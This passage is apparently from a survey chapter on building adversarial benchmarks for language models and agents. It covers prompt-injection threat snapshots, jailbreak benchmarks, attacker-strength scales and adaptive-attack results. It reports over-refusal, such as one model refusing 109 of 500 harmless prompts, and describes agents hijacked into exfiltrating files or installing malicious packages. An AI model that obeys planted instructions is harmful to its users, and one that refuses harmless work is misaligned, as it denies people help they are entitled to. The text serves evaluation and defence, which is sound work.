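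Designers rarely know how strong an attack is until they measure it. *Adaptive Adversaries* ran a baseline attacker against one model 50 times in each scenario. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and less than 20% in nine, including three where it never succeeded. This spread is useful, but it covers only one attacker and one model. The three scenarios without a success may be very hard, or the attacker may have been bad at them.

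A working test needs to specify what the attacker can and cannot do. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark for the software around an agent's model, the attacker controls the content of files the agent processes and can supply untrusted extensions. They cannot call trusted tools or change protected settings directly, so any harm has to come from what the agent does with the files and extensions. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) also distinguishes what the simulated attacker can access from what the benchmark's builders knew when they produced the attacks. The builders used the original task specification and reference information about how to complete the task, so their attacks may be better than those of a stranger who has to guess what the user will ask.

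The point of insertion matters because the same words can be an attack in one place and a legitimate instruction in another. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. The agent should treat that sentence as content if the user asked for a summary, but should send the report if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. A test item therefore has to include the user's request and the system's rules about which sources to trust, as well as the planted text. When Chang and colleagues altered 40 cases from an existing benchmark to vary these properties, some attacks succeeded that had failed in the original cases.

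The success criterion also has to be set before the test. *AgentS4D* has a written codebook of harms and assigns each case a target harm during construction. "Unauthorized access" includes reading a file that the task gave the agent no authority to read, while "data leakage" requires the agent to disclose or transfer the contents. An agent that opens a password file and then stops therefore fails under the first definition but passes under the second. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends reporting whether a score counts attempted or completed behaviour.

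### The threat snapshot

The b3 benchmark puts many of these choices into a single record, the threat snapshot from the previous section. Bazinska and colleagues define it in two halves. The first half is the agent's state:

- what the agent is for and what it can do
- the step at which the threat occurs, and how the agent got there
- the model context, which is everything the model would receive at that step without an attack

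The second half describes the threat:

- its category, meaning the attack's vector, objective and task type
- an insertion function, which puts the attacker's text into the context
- a scoring function, which rates how close the model's output comes to what the attacker wanted

In symbols, $C_t$ is the clean context at step $t$ and $a$ is the attack text. The insertion function turns them into a poisoned context $C_t^p(a)$. The model $m$ then produces an output, and the scoring function $s$ gives that output a number from 0 to 1:

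$$O_t^p(a) = m\left(C_t^p(a)\right), \qquad s\left(O_t^p(a)\right) \in [0,1]$$

The earlier example of a coding assistant with a poisoned file of rules shows how a category becomes a score.

1. *Category.* The attack is an indirect override of the assistant's instructions, and its objective is to add a particular malicious package to the code.
2. *State.* The assistant is reviewing code and is about to call its model.
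3. *Context.* The designers assemble everything the model would see, including the system prompt, tool definitions, earlier messages and project files, and leave a placeholder for the poisoned rule file.
4. *Insertion.* The insertion function puts the attack text into the placeholder and leaves everything else as it was.
5. *Output.* The model responds once to the poisoned context.
6. *Score.* A judge, which in this example is another language model, checks whether the response adds the package or plans to add it.

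In the finished benchmark's version of the snapshot, the attacker wants the assistant to propose code that steals the user's configuration file, and a formula replaces the judge. It takes the share of the expected words that appear in the right order in the assistant's proposed fix, subtracts 0.1 because even unrelated texts share some words, and rescales the result so that a complete match scores 1. If 55% of the words appear in order, the score is (0.55 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 0.5. The b3 benchmark avoids language-model judges because the people writing attacks could see their scores and might have learned to fool the judge rather than the assistant.

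A snapshot lets testers give different models exactly the same test, but it starts after the poisoned file has reached the model. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that b3 cannot measure how likely the file is to get that far, which depends on who may edit it and what checks the surrounding software makes. A high score therefore means the model is easy to manipulate once the poisoned text reaches it. If two companies use models with the same score, one that writes all its own rule files and checks every change is at less risk than one that downloads them from strangers.

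### How b3 found its attacks

The benchmark has ten applications, including the coding assistant, a travel planner and a legal assistant. Each comes in three versions. The first has a system prompt with minimal security instructions. The second has a more detailed prompt and, where relevant, additional harmless material in the context. The third adds a defence to the first by having the same model also act as a judge. This makes 30 snapshots, all of which need attacks.

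Bazinska and colleagues collected attacks through the game mentioned earlier. They recruited 947 users and randomly assigned each to one of seven models. Players read a description of the application and the attack's objective, submitted an attack, and saw the application's response and a score out of 100. Players who scored above 75 moved to the next level, and a leaderboard ranked them by total score. The players produced 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded.

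The researchers then sent every successful attack to all seven models and averaged its scores. They kept the seven attacks with the highest averages for each of the 10 applications at each of the three levels, 210 in total. These were about 0.1% of the collection, or one in 52 of the successful attacks. Their mean score was 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the attacks the researchers released publicly.

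This procedure favours attacks that work on many models. An attack that succeeded completely on one model and failed on the other six would average 0.14 and would probably not make the final set, even though someone targeting that one model would want it. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to strong, widely effective attacks better than it measures resistance to an attacker who has studied one system.

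Selection could also be unfair to the seven models in the game. When the researchers removed each attack's results on the model it was written against, the ranking stayed the same. This doesn't fully rule out bias, because all seven models were also used to decide which attacks to keep. But the seven had about the same average vulnerability as the models outside the game, so any bias is probably small.

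For one model, the full test runs as follows. Each application has 21 attacks, seven from each level, and the benchmark sends all 21 to all three versions of the application. It repeats every attempt five times because a model can respond differently to the same input. This gives

$$21 \text{ attacks} \times 30 \text{ snapshots} \times 5 \text{ repeats} = 3{,}150 \text{ scored outputs.}$$

The model's overall score is the average. But the 3,150 outputs come from only 210 attack texts and ten applications, so they are much weaker evidence about new attacks than outputs from 3,150 separate attacks would be. Repeating each attack more times would give a more precise estimate of how the model responds to these 210 texts, but no information about how it responds to others.

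To test whether the choice of applications affected how models ranked, Bazinska and colleagues built ten new applications and had a language model adapt the attacks to them. The resulting ranking correlated with the original at 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. When they adapted the attacks back to the original applications, which left the attacks weaker, the correlation was 0.57. They conclude that the quality of the attacks affects the ranking more than the choice of applications does. The evidence is thin, since about one random ranking in ten would have a correlation of at least 0.57 with the original.

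### Harmful requests with and without a disguise

Players of the b3 game wrote each attack for one application and objective, so most attacks have no undisguised version for comparison. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark tests each system with a seed prompt in plain form and then in disguise, and applies the same standard to both answers. Any difference between the two answers should come from the disguise, apart from chance and errors in judging.

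A paired design needs suitable seeds. If every system answers the plain request, there is no safeguard for a disguise to get past. If no system would answer the request in any form, the request may not be harmful enough to produce a violation. Maple and colleagues wanted seeds between these extremes and took them from about 12,000 public practice prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark.

They first sent the prompts to 12 systems and had the benchmark's automated judge assess the answers. They kept a prompt only if the judge found at least two answers unsafe. Within each of the eleven hazards, they ranked the remaining prompts by the number of safe answers and kept the top 75, so the highest possible rank went to prompts that ten systems answered safely and two did not. Two human reviewers then chose 24 prompts per hazard, for a total of 264 seeds. They preferred short, direct and grammatical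 requests with a clear harmful purpose that rewriting would not remove.

The requirement of two unsafe answers is weaker than it looks because the judge makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly flagged one safe answer in ten, independently for each system. A prompt that all 12 systems answered safely would then have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least two flags. If it did, it would usually have only two or three, so the ranking would put it near the top. The human reviewers should have removed prompts with no harmful purpose, but they could not tell from the prompt alone whether any system had given an unsafe answer.

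The procedure discards requests that every system refused and tends to discard those that many systems answered, so the seeds are not a random sample of each hazard, as Maple and colleagues note. The percentage of unsafe answers to plain seeds is a useful baseline for disguised versions of the same seeds, but it does not estimate how often a model would answer a typical harmful request.

### Tuning the attacks

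Most published jailbreak techniques have settings, such as which template to use or how heavily to scramble the text, and a poor choice can make a strong technique look weak. Maple and colleagues tried a range of documented settings on about 15 development prompts, roughly one for each hazard, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. They ran these trials on DeepSeek-R1 and two much smaller models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, and left the development prompts out of the final test.

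Choosing the settings on separate prompts keeps luck from inflating the success rates, as it would have if the designers had tried many settings on the 264 seeds and reported the best. But the choice rests on only 15 prompts and three models, and the best settings for those models may not be the best for others. Some techniques also did worse than in their original publications, partly because the original tests used older models and looser definitions of success. A low success rate could therefore mean that a system is robust, or that the benchmark's settings for the technique don't suit that system.

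For the same reason, MLCommons has a rule against testing any model that helped create or tune the attacks. Version 1.0 broke this rule because one technique used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate its prompts, and the eight tested systems included a compressed version of the same model under a slightly different name. The designers noticed this only after running the tests, and kept both the model and the attack.

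Maple and colleagues calculate that the damage is limited. If a share $R$ of the model's answers under attack were unsafe, removing one of the eleven attacks could lower that share by at most $(1-R)/10$. With $R$ at 40%, for example, the largest change would be six percentage points, and they say the model's grade would stay the same. But the calculation covers only the attack that the model helped to generate. The model was also one of the three used to choose settings, which could have made other attacks more effective against it. In the next version, MLCommons plans to compare the underlying models rather than their names.

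Designers who write attacks by hand face a similar problem. Knight and colleagues had experts develop the FORTRESS prompts by probing existing models, which could have made the benchmark hardest for the models they probed most. They divided the probing about equally among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers. That should prevent bias against any one of the four named developers, but models from outside these groups may still have an advantage.

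### Harmless requests as a control

A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would get a perfect score on a benchmark of only harmful requests. It would also get a perfect score on b3, which does not measure whether a model can still do its job. Maple and colleagues call such a system "vacuously safe" and recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores. A capability test would expose a program that refuses everything, but it might miss a model that solves mathematics problems well but refuses any question about chemistry.

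Benign counterparts are a more precise check. Each of the 500 adversarial prompts in FORTRESS is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic, written by the same expert. In one pair, the adversarial prompt is a request to retell a famous 1950 robbery in Boston with the thieves defeating modern security systems, and the benign prompt is a request for an account of what happened. A model that refuses only the first has distinguished the harmful request from the harmless one, while refusing both probably means it is reacting to the subject.

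Knight and colleagues report two scores, each out of 100. The risk score measures how much harmful help a model gives, and the over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses. These are four of the 26 models they tested in 2025:

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6 |

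Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the 26 models, but it refused 109 of the 500 harmless prompts, more than any other model. DeepSeek-R1 refused three. The model o1 had a somewhat higher risk score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused only about a quarter as many harmless prompts. The better choice between the two depends on the use. More refusals might be acceptable in a public chatbot than in a tool for people who study explosives to detect them.

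FORTRESS pairs prompts by topic, but a model can also refuse because of the disguise. Maple and colleagues point out that developers may train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Detecting this takes a fourth kind of prompt:

| | Plain wording | Attacker's disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Baseline for the attack | The attack itself |
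| Harmless request | Shows whether the system refuses the topic | Shows whether the system refuses the disguise |

The MLCommons benchmark has the two kinds of prompt in the top row but lacks the controls. This matters because three of its eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. These systems may have recognised the disguise, failed to understand it, or confused the automated judge, and Maple and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish these explanations. Harmless requests in the same disguises would help, because a system that understood a disguised request for a cake recipe but refused one for a bomb recipe would have shown that it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

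For agents, the equivalent control is the same task without the attack. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* notes that benign counterparts help separate refusal from inability. An assistant that never sends the attacker's email may have resisted the instruction, or it may not know how to use the sending tool. Having the user ask it to send an ordinary email would show whether it can use the tool.

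*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) included a control of this kind. The benchmark tests agents that use "skills", reusable packages of instructions and files, some of which an attacker has altered. On a subset of 60 cases, one coding agent fully completed 50% of the original tasks with clean skills and 31.7% with altered ones. In eight of the 19 attacked tasks it completed, the agent also did what the attacker wanted, which a user who checked only whether the work was done would have missed.

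### Checking that an item tests its category

A mislabelled item can distort a category's score even if the rest of the specification is right. Stanford AIMS Lab cites a study that found prompts with no harmful purpose in existing safety datasets, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that gives such tips counts as unsafe, which makes the reported failure rate too high. A harmful item can also be in the wrong category. The total is then still right, but the category scores mislead anyone who uses them to decide what to fix.

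One way to check a test case is to hide its intended category and see whether someone else can identify it. SkillSafetyBench has 155 cases in 30 categories, which are grouped into six risk domains. Jin and colleagues gave two language models the taxonomy and a description of each case, then asked them to classify the case. On average, the models chose the intended domain for 97.1% of cases and the intended category for 90.6%. Random guessing would get the domain right about 17% of the time and the category about 3% of the time.

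These are good results, but the test was easier than it might have been. The models read the designers' own account of how each attack worked, what failure to expect, and the reasoning behind the case, so they did not have to work out the attack from the altered files. High agreement is therefore direct evidence that the descriptions fit the categories, but only indirect evidence that the attacks do.

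One model disagreed with the designers' category in 14 cases and the other in 15, but the two models agreed with each other on 95.5% of all cases, so both must have rejected the designers' label in at least eight cases. When two independent raters reject the same label, the label may be wrong or the boundary between two categories may be unclear, so designers can review those cases first. Each category has only four to seven cases, so moving one case can noticeably change a category's failure rate.

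Three human experts also reviewed every case, but they saw the intended category and rated how well the case fitted it, along with five other qualities such as realism. This is a weaker test than asking them to identify the category without seeing it, because people may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen. All three made the same overall decision (accept, revise or exclude) on only 60% of the original cases. The team then revised the cases with low scores or disagreements until all 155 met its criteria.

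A case can be in the right category and still have a faulty success criterion. Each case in SkillSafetyBench has its own program that looks for evidence of the attack in the files and logs the agent leaves behind. The two language models also checked whether each program looked for the right evidence. They approved 91.3% of the programs on average, but only 73.1% in the domain that covers attacks on the software an agent runs. That domain also had the lowest attack success rate of the six. Jin and colleagues suggest that agents are more cautious there, but some of the difference could come from programs that miss successful attacks.

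## Levels of adversarial rigour

Two benchmarks can test the same threat in the same scenario and still produce very different scores, because one of them simulates a stronger attacker. Adversarial rigour is the strength of that attacker, and it has at least five dimensions:

- knowledge of the system, such as how its safeguards work or what its system prompt contains
- access, which can mean text replies only, the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or the model's weights
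- adaptation, or whether the attacker can change an attack after seeing how the system responds
- skill in devising attacks
- budget, in attempts, time, money or computation

An attacker can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. Contestants in the email contest knew how the defence worked and faced no penalty for failed attempts, but they never saw the assistant's replies. A researcher with the model's weights and one free afternoon has much more access but much less time. It isn't obvious which attacker is stronger, and a single level number would hide these differences.

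The choice of defence depends on how the attacker finds a message that works. Limiting each account to 20 messages an hour would slow down an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, but not one who works out the right message on a private copy of the model and sends it once.

### A scale with six steps

A rough scale is still useful for comparing benchmarks. The one below defines each step by what the attacker may do. It is a synthesis of existing test designs, not an official standard. A "stand-in" is a model that the attacker can test freely in place of the real target.

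| Step | What the attacker may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain harmful requests | Ask directly for something harmful | Makes no attempt to get past safeguards |
| 2. Static set of published attacks | Use known techniques, in the same form against every system | Fits nothing to any particular model |
| 3. Attacks tuned on stand-in models | Try variations on other models and keep what works | Learns nothing from the target |
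| 4. Attacks that people write for the exact scenario, then replayed | Refine each attack for this application and objective | Cannot change the attacks once the test begins |
| 5. Live automated adaptive attacker | Read each reply and write a new attack in response | Depends on the attacking program and the number of rounds |
| 6. Skilled people who know the safeguards and have a large budget | Study the defence and work on it for weeks, with programs to help | Costs a lot and is hard to repeat identically |

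Version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is between steps 2 and 3. Maple and colleagues took all their techniques from existing work and tuned the settings on three models. During the test, the simulated attacker submits a single prompt and cannot revise it.

The b3 benchmark is at step 4 because people wrote its attacks for its ten applications and could see a score after each attempt. But Bazinska and colleagues collected those attacks on seven models and replayed the best of them on 34, so the attacks were not adapted to any model outside the original seven.

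Security Arena, the benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries*, is at step 5. In each round, a program gives the attacking model its objective and the feedback from earlier rounds. The attacking model writes a new input, the program inserts it into the scenario, and the defending model replies. Only the attacker remembers earlier rounds. The contest ends at the first successful attack or after 15 rounds.

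None of the three reaches step 6. The email contest comes closer because its human attackers knew the defence and could learn from failure, but anyone could enter, so their skill must have varied.

The position on the scale hides some large differences between the three:

| Dimension | MLCommons v1.0 | b3 | Security Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Published techniques | Description of the application and the objective | The objective, plus details that vary by scenario |
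| Access | One text prompt | Replies and scores while writing, none during replay | One designated input, with replies and the scorer's feedback |
| Adaptation | None to the target | While writing only | After every round |
| Skill | Designers adapting other people's techniques | The best attacks from a game with recruited players | Whatever the attacking model can devise |
| Budget | One prompt per interaction | 21 attacks per version of an application, each sent five times | Up to 15 rounds |

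The order of steps 4 and 5 is the least certain part of the scale. Unlike a replayed attack, a live attacker can react to the system. But Bazinska and colleagues chose human attackers because they judged automated attacks too weak for scenarios that depend heavily on context. *Adaptive Adversaries* acknowledges that an attacking model may refuse to write some attacks that a human would write. The strength of a benchmark at step 5 therefore depends on the attacking model and can vary widely.

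### A published standard with four levels

The closest published equivalent is probably WDTA's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024), a standard from the World Digital Technology Academy. It ranks attacks by how much information the attacker has:

- *L1, random.* A program generates ordinary questions in bulk.
- *L2, blind-box.* The attacker uses known techniques, such as role-play, without information about the system.
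- *L3, black-box.* The attacker develops attacks on open-weight models, or revises them after reading the system's replies.
- *L4, white-box.* The attacker has the model's weights and gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output.

L3 combines steps 3 and 5 of the longer scale, although only step 5 involves learning from the target. The ranking doesn't account for skill or budget, so an hour's work by a beginner with the weights counts as L4, while a month's work by an expert without them counts as L3.

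The standard then combines the attack success rates at the four levels into one figure:

$$R = P_1R_{L1} + P_2R_{L2} + P_3R_{L3} + P_4R_{L4}$$

The weights $P_1$ to $P_4$ add up to 100% and should reflect how likely each kind of attack is. For a model whose parameters are available, WDTA suggests 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%. The final score is 100 minus $R$ in percentage points, and a score of 90 or higher is rated "Outstanding".

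If an open-weight model resists every attack from L1 to L3 but fails against 95% of white-box attacks, $R$ is 9.5% and the model scores 90.5, which is outstanding. Weighting by likelihood doesn't make sense here, because someone who has downloaded the model can pick the method that works instead of choosing at random.

In b3, L1 to L3 are levels of defence, one for each version of an application, and the attacks are the same at every level. The levels are not cumulative, since L3 adds a judge to L1 but omits the stronger system prompt of L2. An "L3 result" in b3 is therefore for an application defended by a judge, whereas in the WDTA standard it is for a system tested against a black-box attacker.

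Maple and colleagues also list "tiered attack selection" among the additions in MLCommons version 0.7. Those tiers, numbered 1 to 3, rank attack mechanisms for reporting. They don't indicate how much the attacker knows or how long the attacker may keep trying.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

Security evaluators had a formal way of rating attackers long before language models. The Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for its evaluators, includes a method for calculating attack potential, roughly the effort an attack requires. The ISO/IEC version, ISO/IEC 18045, has the same technical content, as Common Criteria's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms.

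Evaluators give each attack points for five factors and add them up. In the November 2022 edition, the points are:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted (for example, shared under a confidentiality agreement) 3, sensitive (known to certain teams at the developer) 7, critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
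| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, less than a day needed 1, less than a month 4, a month or more 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

If the attacker cannot get enough access to complete the attack, it counts as impossible in that setting, whatever its other points.

The total determines which certification levels the product can still meet. These levels run from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 and are named after the part of the Common Criteria that covers vulnerability analysis.

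| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential | Highest level the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both require resistance to an attacker with Basic potential but differ in how evaluators look for weaknesses. From AVA_VAN.3 up, evaluators also search conference papers and university theses for attacks. At the top two levels, they must examine all the design evidence using a method they set out in advance.

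The cheapest successful attack decides the result. If $S$ is the set of attacks that succeed, and $T$, $E$, $K$, $W$ and $Q$ are an attack's points for time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, the product's resistance is

$$\min_{a \in S}\left(T_a + E_a + K_a + W_a + Q_a\right).$$

One successful attack rated at 21 points defeats a claim to AVA_VAN.5, even if a hundred other attacks fail. The same product would look excellent if it were judged by the average attack success rate, which would be about 1%. Evaluators find only some of the attacks that exist, so the lowest-rated successful attack may have a lower rating than the lowest they report, but it cannot have a higher one if they have assigned the points correctly.

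An example in the manual shows how a limit on attempts is scored in points. Users choose a code of at least four different digits, without sequences such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses but resets its count every five minutes, so a careful attacker can make 60 guesses an hour. Finding the code takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. The manual gives this attack a total of one point, although its table seems to give two, one for needing up to a week and one for easy access. Either way, the limit adds almost nothing to the score, because the attacker can wait for the count to reset.

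### Rating an attack on a chatbot

Suppose a shop's chatbot must never reveal the discount code in its system prompt. A hobbyist familiar with jailbreaks opens a free account and tries published tricks for ten days until one works. The attack gets two points for time, three for proficiency, none for knowledge, four for needing less than a month of access, and none for equipment. The total is nine, which is Basic, so the chatbot fails at every level.

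If the hobbyist's tricks had all failed, the cheapest successful attack might have needed much more:

| Factor | What the attack needed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months | 7 |
| Expertise | An expert | 6 |
| Knowledge | Documents that the shop shares only with partners, under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Opportunity | Three weeks of access to the chatbot | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised hardware for testing attacks on stand-in models | 4 |
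| Total | | 24 |

This is at the top of the High band, and the chatbot could meet AVA_VAN.4.

If the expert then posts the successful message online, anyone can paste it into the chatbot within a minute, with no expertise or special equipment. The total falls from 24 to zero or one, even though the chatbot has not changed. The manual notes that freely distributed tools can replace expertise, but a jailbreak may be only a paragraph of text, so the drop can be sudden and almost complete. A rating for a chatbot would therefore need a date and a fresh search for published attacks.

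Several of the factors fit AI systems badly. The window of opportunity measures days of access and copies of the product, which suits smart cards because an attack may destroy the card. For a chatbot, the number of messages matters more, as does whether the company notices and closes the account. If anyone can download the model, an attacker has unlimited copies and nobody monitors the attack.

The table also has no factor for what AI researchers call access. Some attacks are easier when the attacker can see output probabilities as well as text, but these probabilities are neither secret design information nor extra time with the product.

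Expertise is difficult to score because an attacker can use a model to supply it. A layman could set up an automated attacker like the one in Security Arena and leave it running for an afternoon. If access to a capable model counts as standard equipment, which seems right when anyone can buy it, this attack scores about one point. A chatbot that resists every attack except this one would then get the same rating as a chatbot that reveals the code to anybody who asks. Many attacks on AI systems would probably fall into the lowest band, where attacks are not distinguished from one another.

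Chance also complicates the rating, because a chatbot may refuse the same message 49 times and comply on the fiftieth. Common Criteria leaves unlikely chance events out of the basic calculation, though evaluators may use them to justify a different rating. One solution is to convert chance into time, as in the guessing example. If a message works once in 50 attempts and is sent once a minute, it succeeds in under an hour on average and gets no points for time.

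These problems require different factors and values, but they don't undermine the idea of rating a system by its easiest successful attack. The manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows them to be adjusted for different technologies.

### Profiles instead of totals

Adding points hides which dimension made an attack difficult. If every other dimension scores zero, an expert who needs one day scores six and a layman who needs two months scores seven, so both attacks are rated Basic. But a strict limit on messages might stop the layman and would hardly inconvenience the expert.

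Zhang avoids this problem by giving each attacker a separate tier for each of six attributes and never adding the tiers up. Five of the attributes have five tiers, and infrastructure has four. The scheme is for developers deciding whether to release a model's weights, and it covers people who want to use the model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zhang's two example profiles are a radicalised graduate researcher working alone and a criminal group of five people.

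| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writes prompts in existing products | Makes breakthroughs that others thought impossible | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery | 3 | 2 |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | 2 | 3 |
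| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 | 3 |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 | 2 |

Someone might call both the researcher and the criminals "moderately capable", but they need different tests. The researcher already knows the science, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning and using testers with expertise in the field. The criminals lack knowledge of their target, so testers should check whether the model supplies it over several closely spaced sessions.

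The profiles also address vague language in developers' safety policies. Zhang looked at how twelve developers describe the attackers they worry about. The policy from Magic, a developer of coding models, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computation. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either, and four don't describe the attacker at all. A tester can set an experiment's budget from Magic's description, but not from a term as vague as "well-resourced".

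The tiers are less precise than they look. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer AI products, which fits the first technical tier, but assigns the second, which is for people who run their own models. Zhang also places the criminal group, which rents its infrastructure, in the tier for attackers who control their own. If the scheme's own examples can be off by one tier, different evaluators may well disagree about real attackers, and Zhang does not report testing this.

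The evidence behind the tiers is also uneven. For money, Zhang started from the costs of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which fell in the two lowest tiers, so there is little data for the higher tiers. For time, Zhang used the planning periods of 272 terrorism cases and the time intruders spent inside computer networks before anyone detected them. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an attack.

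A benchmark designer could still use the profiles to justify choices that are often arbitrary. The attacker's time and money should determine how many attempts the test allows. Technical sophistication should determine the method, so a test for the lowest tier might use only jailbreak prompts, while a test for the fourth tier might include retraining the model. All eight systems in the MLCommons benchmark have open weights, but its attacker can only write prompts. Its results therefore don't cover people who download a model and train its safeguards away.

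Organisation and infrastructure are harder to build into such a benchmark. A private laboratory makes a dangerous answer more useful to the attacker, but it doesn't help the attacker get that answer out of the model. Like the Common Criteria points, the six attributes leave out motivation. The Common Criteria manual explains that, except in extreme cases, it is difficult to infer the probability of an attack from the attacker's motivation.

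### Should testers have more access than attackers?

Evaluators disagree about whether a test should imitate likely attackers or give testers every advantage. Several policies in Zhang's survey call for realistic testing. Microsoft's, for example, ties the resources for testing to those available to real actors. The argument is that failures under unrealistic conditions can mislead developers. If testers can break the email assistant only by searching through its weights, and the weights are well protected, the developer might spend months on that weakness and neglect planted emails that anyone can send. For similar reasons, the WDTA standard suggests a weight of zero for white-box attacks on closed models.

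Zhang replies that realism depends on the attacker, so "realistic" means little until the tester specifies who is attacking. An attack that needs the model's weights is unrealistic for an angry customer of a closed chatbot, but it is an ordinary method against an open-weight model, whose developer cannot take the weights back after release.

Benchmarks that aim for realism may achieve it on only one dimension. The MLCommons attacker has the same access as an ordinary chatbot user but, unlike that user, cannot rephrase a request after a refusal. Security Arena allows rephrasing, but it also gives its attacker feedback from the scorer, which is too generous because a real attacker would often lack it. It stops after 15 rounds to save computation, which is probably too strict a limit.

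One reason to give testers more access is that they have little time. An evaluation may last a few weeks, while a popular system faces many attackers for years. Common Criteria evaluators assume that factors such as time and knowledge of the system can partly replace one another, so a tester with the design documents may find in a week what an outsider would find in six months. Another reason is that secrets leak, so a system that is safe only while its prompt stays secret may not be safe for long.

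There is a logical argument too. Let $A_{\text{text}}$ be the attacks open to someone who can only send text, and $A_{\text{full}}$ the attacks open to someone who can send text and also has the weights. The second set contains the first, so if $h(a)$ is the harm that attack $a$ causes,

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{text}}} h(a) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{full}}} h(a).$$

A system that withstands the best attack with full access also withstands the best attack through text alone. The reverse does not follow, and a failure with full access doesn't show that the system would fail against an ordinary user.

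This argument is weaker in practice because testers can't know they have found the best attack. A program that uses the weights to search for attacks can fail where a person typing prompts would succeed. Some early defences for image classifiers looked strong because they disrupted the gradients that attack programs relied on, but other attacks then broke them. Tests with extra access should therefore supplement realistic attempts, not replace them. Extra access can also make comparisons between models unfair, because outside testers can get the weights of open models but not closed ones.

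The Common Criteria scheme offers a way to combine the two positions. At AVA_VAN.5, evaluators look for weaknesses using the product's design and implementation, including the source code for software, then rate each attack by what a real attacker would need. An attack that depends on secret information gets more points, up to 11 for the secrecy. If nothing else makes the attack difficult, 11 points is enough only for AVA_VAN.2, so a developer cannot reach the higher levels just by keeping the design secret.

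AI evaluators could do the same by searching for attacks with access to the weights and the system prompt, trying each successful attack through the public interface, and publishing what it required on every dimension. A developer worried about ordinary users could then focus on the attacks that need only text, and a developer about to release the weights could consider all of them. This seems better than choosing one level of access for everybody. But the ratings would depend on judgement, because evaluators often have to estimate how long an outsider would take to find an attack that the evaluators found with inside access.

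## What changes when the attacker gets stronger

Researchers measure how much an attacker's strength affects a benchmark's result by changing only the attacker and keeping the tasks and the system the same. For example, in a US government test in January 2025, ready-made attacks hijacked an AI agent at most 11% of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks for that agent, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

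### Attacks written for one model

The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran this test. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time.

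The testers worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting. They measured success on other office tasks, because an attack tuned on a few tasks might work only on those. The new attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's other three settings (travel, banking and the messaging program Slack), so a real attacker may not need to know much about where the agent works.

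This version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor had, but anyone who looked only at its scores on those attacks would have greatly overestimated how well the model could resist an attacker who studied it. The test shows that much stronger attacks existed, but it covered only one model, which is now old, and CAISI does not report how much work it took to find the new attacks.

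*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) audited twelve published defences and found a similar gap. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of them, but adaptive attackers defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

Repeating the same attack can also help, even if the attacker learns nothing between attempts. CAISI tried each attack 25 times across five malicious tasks, such as running a harmful program. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts.

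### From one round to fifteen

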